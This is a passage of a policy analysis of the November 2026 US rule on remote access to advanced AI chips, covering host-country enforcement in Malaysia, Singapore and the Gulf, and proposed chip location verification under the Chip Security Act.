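The second main part of the rule restricts exports by destination, regardless of who will use the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

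Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets the reporting conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that these are monthly. Under this exemption, an American cloud company can bring 10,000 chips into Johor without the licence, while a Malaysian company there needs one to import ten.

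BIS can justify the difference on the grounds that it has easier access to an American company's records and managers. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a large commercial advantage over local ones, and a Malaysian competitor with only Malaysian customers would have reason to call that protectionism.

The exclusion does not seem to cover the remote access control. If the American company in Johor rents 5,000 H100s to ByteDance, it needs a licence, as any other company would. Outside the five countries, a local data centre can usually import chips freely until its Chinese customers exceed the threshold. Inside them, BIS reviews a non-American owner's purchase before the chips arrive and can ask about customers then.

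### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a Taiwanese factory make them. BIS had already told factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer or its parent company is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Those countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, where a Chinese company might set up a design office.

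Garcia Herrero describes this as a licence requirement for chips designed in China or the four Southeast Asian countries. That is slightly too broad, because a factory can rebut the presumption in some cases. Even so, a Singaporean designer of ordinary network or phone processors may now need more evidence, or a licence, before a factory will deliver its chips.

BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the allocations for each country. It kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips in its worldwide form. Without that rule, many chips made in Taiwan and shipped to Norway or Japan would have fallen outside US law, and the remote access control would have had little to apply to.

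The repeal also ended the control on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad on fewer than 760 H100s, or under a licence, can generally take the weights back to China, unless the licence forbids it or another control applies. BIS is trying to limit how much computing power such companies get, but has mostly stopped controlling what they produce with it.

### Chips already abroad

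BIS has firm authority over new chips, because it has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Its authority over chips already in a foreign data centre is easier to dispute. Suppose a Thai company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and starts renting them to a Chinese developer in 2027. No chip moves, and under BIS's 2009 reasoning the Thai company is still using its own machines to provide a service.

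The 2018 law does not mention remote access, and opponents of the rule can also argue that the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if BIS could already control it. In BIS's favour, a change of end use alone can count as an in-country transfer, and serving Chinese developers above the threshold is a new end use.

BIS's argument seems plausible but might not succeed in court. The bill is weaker evidence against that argument than it looks, because the bill would let BIS control rentals directly, which the November rule does not attempt. A court may never decide the question, since the 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. The Thai company may also care more about its next order from Nvidia than about whether BIS is right. The threat of future export restrictions therefore works even if BIS has no legal power over the old chips.

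The legal status of rentals before November 2026 is also disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. Wiley concludes that export controls did not previously bar such access, which supports the operators. BIS also strengthens their case by repeatedly describing the restrictions as new in its own text.

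Some past deals may still have been illegal for other reasons, for example because a lease of whole servers amounted to a transfer or because there was a known military use. An operator therefore has to decide before 17 February whether to seek a licence, which requires it to describe its Chinese customers. That description could become evidence about what it did earlier.

### What an operator can know about its customers

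BIS requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese owners. The control also covers indirect access, such as when a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a reseller in Singapore that rents them to a developer in Beijing.

Data centre operators can object that they have no contract with a reseller's customers and cannot demand their ownership records. The reseller may also refuse to name its customers, because the operator could then offer them a lower price.

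This objection is weaker for large contracts. At the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed, a customer that rents 760 H100s for a year pays about $13 million. Such a customer usually reserves particular machines, and its engineers need accounts and technical support. An operator that sells on this scale can reasonably insist on knowing the final user and refuse a reseller that will not name it.

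Small contracts are harder to screen, because a Chinese developer could rent 100 chips through each of twenty front companies. The operator might see twenty seemingly unrelated customers with registered offices in Singapore. Identical software, shared network addresses or simultaneous heavy use would be reasons to ask questions, but a customer can hide some of these signs. Encryption also keeps an operator from seeing much of what a customer does.

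A supplier one step further away knows even less. The manufacturer that sells servers to the data centre needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the Chinese use, and it relies mostly on what the data centre tells it. As with Megaspeed, each company in the chain has some reason not to ask too many questions.

### Recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, because it says those used by online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets Chinese companies keep serving shoppers and viewers abroad from nearby data centres, and lets the owners of those data centres keep some of their largest contracts.

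A recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, and ByteDance needs both. It could say that 10,000 chips in Malaysia serve its video apps, but train a chatbot on some of them at night, when fewer people are watching.

An operator might notice that a customer is training a large model, because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of viewers. But companies also train their recommender systems on large clusters, which can look much the same from outside. A reliable check would need access to the customer's software, which few customers would allow.

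Even a company that complies with the exception can benefit from it indirectly. If ByteDance moves its recommender systems to exempt chips abroad, it frees chips in China for training language models. The exception also fits poorly with one of BIS's reasons for the rule. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and recommender systems determine which claims millions of people see. BIS could reply that the exempt chips add little to that danger, because social media companies ran effective recommender systems on much weaker hardware.

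### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Shortly before, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule and could use it to answer its critics. Both accounts can be true if the Treasury and the council wrote most of the text and BIS prepared it for publication. Other departments often comment on export rules, so their involvement is less surprising than its announcement.

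Who wrote the rule may affect how it works, though it probably doesn't affect whether the rule is valid, because BIS issued it under its own authority. BIS staff will decide the licences and answer questions about terms like "linked data centers", and they may find this harder if they did not choose the words. An operator could also reasonably wonder whether BIS is distancing itself from a policy it will have to enforce.

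### Will customers turn to Chinese chips?

A common objection to export controls is that they send customers to Chinese suppliers. The remote access rule could do this if Chinese developers used more chips from Huawei and Cambricon at home, or if data centres in Southeast Asia installed those chips to keep their Chinese tenants.

Neither can replace much of the rented capacity soon. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. A developer would therefore need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace each H100, or 1,700 to 3,000 to match the rule's threshold. It would need even more to replace Blackwell chips. AI companies also compete with phone and car makers for limited capacity at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and China is short of high-bandwidth memory.

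The objection is stronger over several years. As with memory chips, customers that can no longer get the better foreign product have to pay for the development of the domestic one. A data centre in Johor that has lost its Chinese tenants also has spare buildings and electricity, and might install Huawei's chips once Huawei has enough to export. That depends largely on whether American cloud companies take over the space first.

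The loss to China depends on how much computing power it rents abroad. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented computing power makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. The 2026 share means that renting adds about 30 per cent to what China has at home. This estimate is a little below the others, but replacing the rented capacity would still take years of Chinese chip production if domestic factories cannot expand quickly. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

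### The first weeks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all of its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If releases depended only on computing power, this would mean that Moonshot gets at least half of it from abroad.

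The condition in that prediction may not be met, because Moonshot could keep some access through licensed data centres, smaller rentals or computing in the United States. The sources are also anonymous and describe what they expect, so the prediction is better evidence of how much Moonshot relies on foreign chips than of what the rule will do.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against "distillation", the practice of training a model on the answers of a better one. That cause has little to do with the rule, but the source added that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion weights, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Such improvements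 could offset part of the lost computing power.

Stan reports that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a New York company that is building an exchange for computing power. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian data centres with Chinese customers now had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American ones.

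One would expect this if the rule were working, but the price change was measured from a date more than two weeks before BIS published the rule. The price is still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Jain's company would profit from a busier market in spare capacity, so he has some incentive to say the market is getting busier.

The same hardware costs far more in China, where Stan puts the price of a B300 server on Shenzhen's grey market at up to $3.4 million. If the server has the usual eight chips, that is up to about $425,000 per chip, almost ten times what Indosat paid per Blackwell chip in 2025. Such prices make smuggling more attractive, and the rule may push them higher by removing the legal alternative.

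The owners and lenders behind Southeast Asia's data centres could also lose money. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Bridge and DayOne, which both depend heavily on ByteDance, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of those ten and are considering selling them, which will be harder if buyers doubt that the tenants can stay.

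Banks have arranged $48 billion in shared loans for the region's data centres since 2023, and the largest known lenders are local banks. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in Malaysia alone in the first nine months of 2026. Some of these projects relied on expected Chinese demand.

BIS may still change the rule in response to the comments it receives or to trade talks with China. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January 2027, and that China can use its dominance in rare earths as leverage in the talks. The truce ends nine days before the comment period closes and more than five weeks before existing operators need their licences.

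## What host governments do: Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states

BIS can require a licence for chips in a Malaysian data centre, but its agents cannot enter the building without Malaysia's consent. Under international law, a government may, within disputed limits, make rules about what people do abroad, but its officials may not search a warehouse, seize servers or arrest anyone in another country unless that country agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction between making and enforcing rules in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

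American investigators therefore depend on the host government. Singapore facilitated BIS's inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). When the FBI wanted to trace Megaspeed's chips in Indonesia, Indonesian officials carried out a raid. They found server racks with the processors missing, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

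Prosecutors face a similar limit when they seek extradition, which usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A sale that violates only the EAR may not qualify if the host country has no comparable law.

### Malaysia: a permit for chips on their way out

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The trade ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for goods not on Malaysia's control list. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. The ministry described the permit requirement as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

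Parliament passed the act mainly to stop trade that helps build weapons of mass destruction, so an exporter might argue that it does not cover uses such as training a chatbot in Shenzhen. Listing the chips would greatly weaken that argument.

A company needs the permit only when chips leave Malaysia. It can import 1,000 H100s, install them and rent them to a developer in Beijing without one. In July 2025 US law was no stricter on rentals, because BIS had no general licence requirement for them either. The two countries' rules have differed since November 2026, and a rental that needs a US licence may still need no approval from Malaysia.

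In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that committed it to align with American export controls through its own regulations. Whatever force that commitment now has, Malaysian prosecutors can bring charges only for offences under Malaysian law.

Malaysia's government began checking past shipments just before the new US rule appeared. Ang reports that on 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether lawfully. Six days later a deputy minister told parliament about the review (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government is also investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian unit.

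Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting because "we cannot simply accuse". On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the US rules without knowing who imported the chips. He had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

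His complaint is only partly convincing. Malaysian customs receives a declaration for each commercial import, so the government should already have the importers' names. But it probably lacks an easy way to pick out the AI servers, since ordinary customs codes group them with other computers. Malaysia could solve this itself by requiring importers to register advanced chips.

The US government may not have had a complete list either, because most sales to Malaysian-owned companies needed no US licence before November 2026. The new licences and the monthly reports on American-owned data centres should gradually provide the missing information for new chips, if BIS shares it.

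Malaysia has told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the US rule and to avoid Megaspeed and its blacklisted affiliates. The News International describes this both as a request and as an order. If it was only a request, an operator that ignored it would risk its supply of American chips but might not be breaking Malaysian law.

### Singapore: charges for lying to the supplier

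Singapore bases its export controls on lists that groups of countries have agreed on. It does not enforce controls that another country imposes alone, a position Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated after the November rule. But Tham reports that Wong also promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to get around such controls.

Those two positions are compatible because Singapore charges fraud. An American server maker asks its customer who will use the servers because US law gives it reason to. If the customer lies, Singapore can prosecute the lie as fraud against the supplier, without having to prove a breach of the EAR or even that the servers reached China.

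This approach suits Singapore because most of the chips that companies order there are shipped directly to other countries. Customers in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 per cent of its chips are used there, according to the 2025 figures Tham cites. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, but its police can investigate a Singaporean company that ordered the server under false pretences.

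The main case began in February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, worked for the Aperia Group, a local technology business. Prosecutors say they and the group's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. They allegedly made these false claims between November 2023, when the headquarters test took effect, and February 2025. Li Ming, the third man charged that month, allegedly told Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, adds that the servers went to Singapore and then Malaysia.

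By July 2026 Singapore had also charged Lim and four companies. Police had seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a S$55 million bungalow.

In November Singapore brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers. Shi held senior posts at two companies that bought the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of S$500,000, or both. *Nvidia chips fraud* dates the charges to 13 November, but *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) dates them to 12 November.

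The charges against Shi, which remain unproven, extend the fraud approach to a later buyer. The prosecution treats the servers as the proceeds of someone else's crime, so a later buyer can be guilty of acquiring them. Shi is not accused of lying to Dell or Super Micro. If each server held eight H100s and cost the $245,000 that Megaspeed recorded for such a machine, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips and be worth about $225 million.

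This case is separate from the American one over Megaspeed and has different defendants, though both involve Super Micro servers. CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the American case accuse Shuwei Shao of using his companies as a front.

Accounts also differ on how the Singapore case started. Tan links it to an American investigation of DeepSeek. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that an anonymous tip had prompted it and that the tip had not come from any country. He had reason to stress this, since a government that refuses to enforce American controls would not want to appear to be acting on American orders.

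Fraud charges would not cover a Singaporean company that truthfully told its supplier it would rent servers to Alibaba. A fraud case may also be harder to make if the supplier's own staff knew where the servers were going, as US prosecutors allege Super Micro's co-founder did. Singapore's prosecutions help BIS only while American rules make suppliers ask about end users, because if suppliers stopped asking, buyers would give fewer false answers.

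### The Gulf: chips in return for conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated from a different position. BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to either country since 2023, so the US government could set conditions before the chips arrived. There were also few buyers, and some were state-backed. Abu Dhabi can make a credible promise on behalf of G42, its main AI company, more easily than the Malaysian government could for 117 projects with many owners.

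G42 began phasing out Chinese hardware in 2023, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate.

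Saudi Arabia took a similar approach through Humain, a state-owned AI company founded that month. Humain's chief executive has said the company will not buy equipment from Huawei. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not specify those requirements in its announcement.

The numbers people quote for these deals often mix plans with licences:

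| | Agreed or planned | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Microsoft: the equivalent of 60,400 A100s; G42: up to 35,000 GB300s | Microsoft: the equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300s | Not established |

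All these figures are from 2025, and later licences may have raised them. The 500,000 figure comes from unnamed sources who described a preliminary agreement to Reuters, so it was never a firm commitment. The Biden administration licensed Microsoft's deliveries. The number of chips G42 and Humain had installed by late 2026 is not established.

The approvals are also hard to compare because they are stated in different units. A GB300 has about 12 times the TPP of an A100, so Microsoft's approval for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s amounts to about 5,000 GB300s. G42's approval is about seven times as large. Its 2.1 billion TPP is more than twice what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the whole UAE for 2025 to 2027, although an approved national operator could have received more.

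The 35,000 GB300s licensed for G42 would fill only a small part of the planned Stargate UAE campus. A rack of 72 chips draws about 135 kilowatts, so 35,000 need about 66 megawatts before cooling. The first phase of the campus is 200 megawatts, and the full site is 5 gigawatts. G42 needs many more licences to fill it, so the United States has kept most of its leverage.

Having American companies run the machines gives Washington oversight that it lacks in Malaysia, because OpenAI and Oracle can see who has an account and a US court can order them to hand over records wherever their customers are. But these companies also profit from keeping their data centres full. For the chips that G42 and Humain run themselves, Washington relies more on the host government's promises. If the UAE or Saudi Arabia ever had as much computing power as it wanted, threatening to withhold the next shipment would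 be much less effective.

Critics also object to placing so much advanced hardware in states that keep close commercial ties with China. Supporters reply that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei. Because China is short of chips itself, that argument is about who will supply the region in the 2030s.

### How five governments answered the November rule

None of the five countries that now need a licence for advanced chips refused to cooperate, and their responses differed mostly in how much they promised.

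Singapore's ministries asked for "trusted access" for the country's companies in a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS the day after BIS announced the rule, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. The two governments also agreed to keep communicating about the chip investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Wong was more worried about chips used in Singapore than about those only billed there.

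Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared and did not want to be a transshipment hub. Ang quotes her as promising closer scrutiny of data centres.

Indonesia announced that it would form a common position among its ministries, strengthen enforcement of its own rules, and talk with Washington about licensing. The digital minister, Meutya Hafid, also urged data centres to know their customers and what those customers compute, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). She reassured the public that recommender systems fall outside the rule. That exception seems to apply only to the control on remote access, so an Indonesian company would still need a licence to import chips for a recommender system.

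In Brazil, President Lula's government said it was assessing the effects of the US rule (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The rule could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that it encourages through a programme called Redata (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). The supercomputer is an example of what host governments dislike about the rule, since Brazil would need US permission for a public machine even if no Chinese company ever used it.

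Malaysia gave the most mixed response. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari, while in Shenzhen, said Malaysia wanted clarification on licensing and on data centre services for third parties. He told operators to comply and argued that clear rules would help investors. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies, but would not let those conditions stop companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

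The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that, under the condition Anwar described, American companies may export chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule does not appear to contain that condition. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, since he said he had raised the matter with President Trump and the US trade representative.

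Nvidia acted faster than any of these governments. By 26 November, Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to ship. This went further than the rule, which still lets suppliers apply for licences. Indonesia's digital ministry said the companies had not officially notified it. Host governments have no obvious way to make a company sell, though they can negotiate with BIS over a regulation.

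The American threat to punish countries that "tolerate evasion" gives the hosts a reason to cooperate. Besides import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may impose new licence requirements, put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary does not define "tolerating evasion". Malaysia's request for proof before it acts could be seen as ordinary legal caution or as tolerance, and BIS would decide which.

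### Whose law should apply?

This dispute predates AI. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave Washington no authority over people in Europe who held them. A court in The Hague ordered an American-owned Dutch company to deliver its equipment despite the ban. The United States lifted the ban that November.

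A host can make much the same case today. The data centre, its owner and its electricity supply are Malaysian, so Malaysia should decide whom it serves. The host loses investment because of a rule it had no say in. It may also want to stay neutral between its two largest trading partners, which is difficult if one of them decides which of the other's companies may rent a computer in Johor. A restriction imposed after a chip has been lawfully sold also looks more like a claim over someone else's property than a condition of sale.

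The American answer is that nobody has to buy American chips, that a supplier may refuse a customer, and that a government may make its suppliers do so. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). On this view, BIS decides who gets the next shipment but does not govern Malaysia, because the Malaysian owner can refuse the conditions by going without the chips.

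That reasoning is strongest for new chips from an American company and weakens with distance from the original sale. A Malaysian company that bought used H100s from another Malaysian company in 2025 never agreed to anything with BIS. The reasoning is weaker still for chips that no American company designed or made, which the foreign direct product rules can also cover. Consent also means less when one company supplies most of the world's best AI processors, though a buyer's lack of alternatives does not normally give it a right to the goods.

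Anwar conceded part of the American case. He compared the US condition to a Saudi investor in Malaysia's oil sector requiring that the oil be processed in Saudi Arabia. He therefore seems to accept that a foreign company can set terms for its own business, and to object only when those terms bind others.

That distinction works for a Chinese company that brings Huawei chips to Johor. It is harder to apply to a Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia that makes advanced processors with American equipment. Malaysia would regard the factory as a Chinese investment producing for its own market. BIS would regard the chips as products of American technology that need a licence to go to China. Malaysia could let the factory open and export its chips, but it could not make an American company service the machines.

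## Finding out where chips are: location checks and inspectors

Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that he could not enforce the American rules without a list of who had imported the chips. BIS has a similar problem, because it has no routine way to locate a server that has left its supplier. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills in the defence bill of December 2026, is meant to give it a way to do so.

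### What the Chip Security Act would require

The original bill of May 2025, as U.S. Congress published it, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed it since, but its main terms were:

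- Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days on the available methods, and within a year would require one on exported AI chips.
- The requirement would cover data centre chips and computers containing them, including reexports and in-country transfers. It would leave out gaming cards, ordinary processors, network switches and all chips in the United States.
- Acceptable methods would include audits at the site, signal-delay checks, and regular statements from an American operator that all its chips are accounted for.
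- Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, and could make companies supply the information.
- Commerce could waive the requirements on several conditions, including an undue burden on American competitiveness, after 30 days' notice to Congress.

If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first checks would be due by the end of 2027. A chip that stayed where it was would need no new mechanism, though Commerce could still verify its location.

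The June version also gives Commerce more freedom. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, while the June version says only that the rule "may" do so. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the site audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

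*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defence bill. The three are the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The negotiated text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then in both chambers for a final vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

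### Measuring distance by delay

The method that has attracted the most interest relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines it in detail. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor and the nearest "landmark server", a trusted computer at a known address, is in Singapore.

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
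2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature identifies the chip, and the random number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The server converts the delay into a distance.

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, according to *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away (200 × 10 ÷ 2). Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip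 is not there under either calculation.

The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance. A chip in the next building with a slow connection could also take 10 milliseconds to reply, and each extra millisecond raises the limit by 100 kilometres, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. The check is useful because delaying a reply can only make a chip look farther away.

This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre in Johor from another. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says a chip could use such measurements to determine "to a limited degree" that it is in North America and not northeast Asia. Chips near a border are harder to place. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary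 networks often take longer. Checks from several servers narrow the area, so proposals call for many servers near high-risk borders.

The chip maker has to do most of the work. It must give each chip a protected key, update the firmware so that the chip responds to location checks, and probably run the servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher server figure is $12.50 per chip. That excludes the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail the check.

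Advanced chips can already sign messages, and researchers have demonstrated a simple version of the location check on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia has built its own version as optional software. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. Smugglers presumably would not install it, so it mainly helps honest owners keep track of their equipment.

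Even a compulsory check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it misses diversion during shipping or storage. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a well-equipped adversary could manipulate the network or compromise a landmark server. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by keys. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

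A chip that never responds to location checks would keep working, since the bill does not require a way to switch it off. The missing responses would only give BIS a reason to investigate.

### Security and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. But his account is easy to believe, since Nvidia already offers similar software.

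Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates its protections by replying that the text explicitly forbids these things. The June version says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. It would not stop Commerce from requiring one under some other power, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement authority.

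Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues more broadly that the location feature itself would give attackers a new way in. The basic check needs only a signed random number and no access to a customer's data, so the added risk looks small if engineers implement it well. Some risk would remain because any code that answers messages from a network can contain mistakes. A central record of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would also interest spies and thieves.

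China objects to location checks partly out of distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, citing calls in the US Congress for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Chips that BIS licenses for China would need location checks too. Supporters can reply that a check reveals only a location the buyer has already declared, but the buyer has to trust Nvidia that the firmware does nothing else.

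Buyers in friendlier countries may share this worry. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government. US agents have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reuters' sources cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices are placed in suspect shipments rather than built into the chips, but that distinction may not reassure foreign customers.

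The answer depends partly on who runs the servers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers run them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Megaspeed case supports CSET's view, because Nvidia did not tell the government when it stopped selling to a customer that had refused an inspection.

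### The people who follow up

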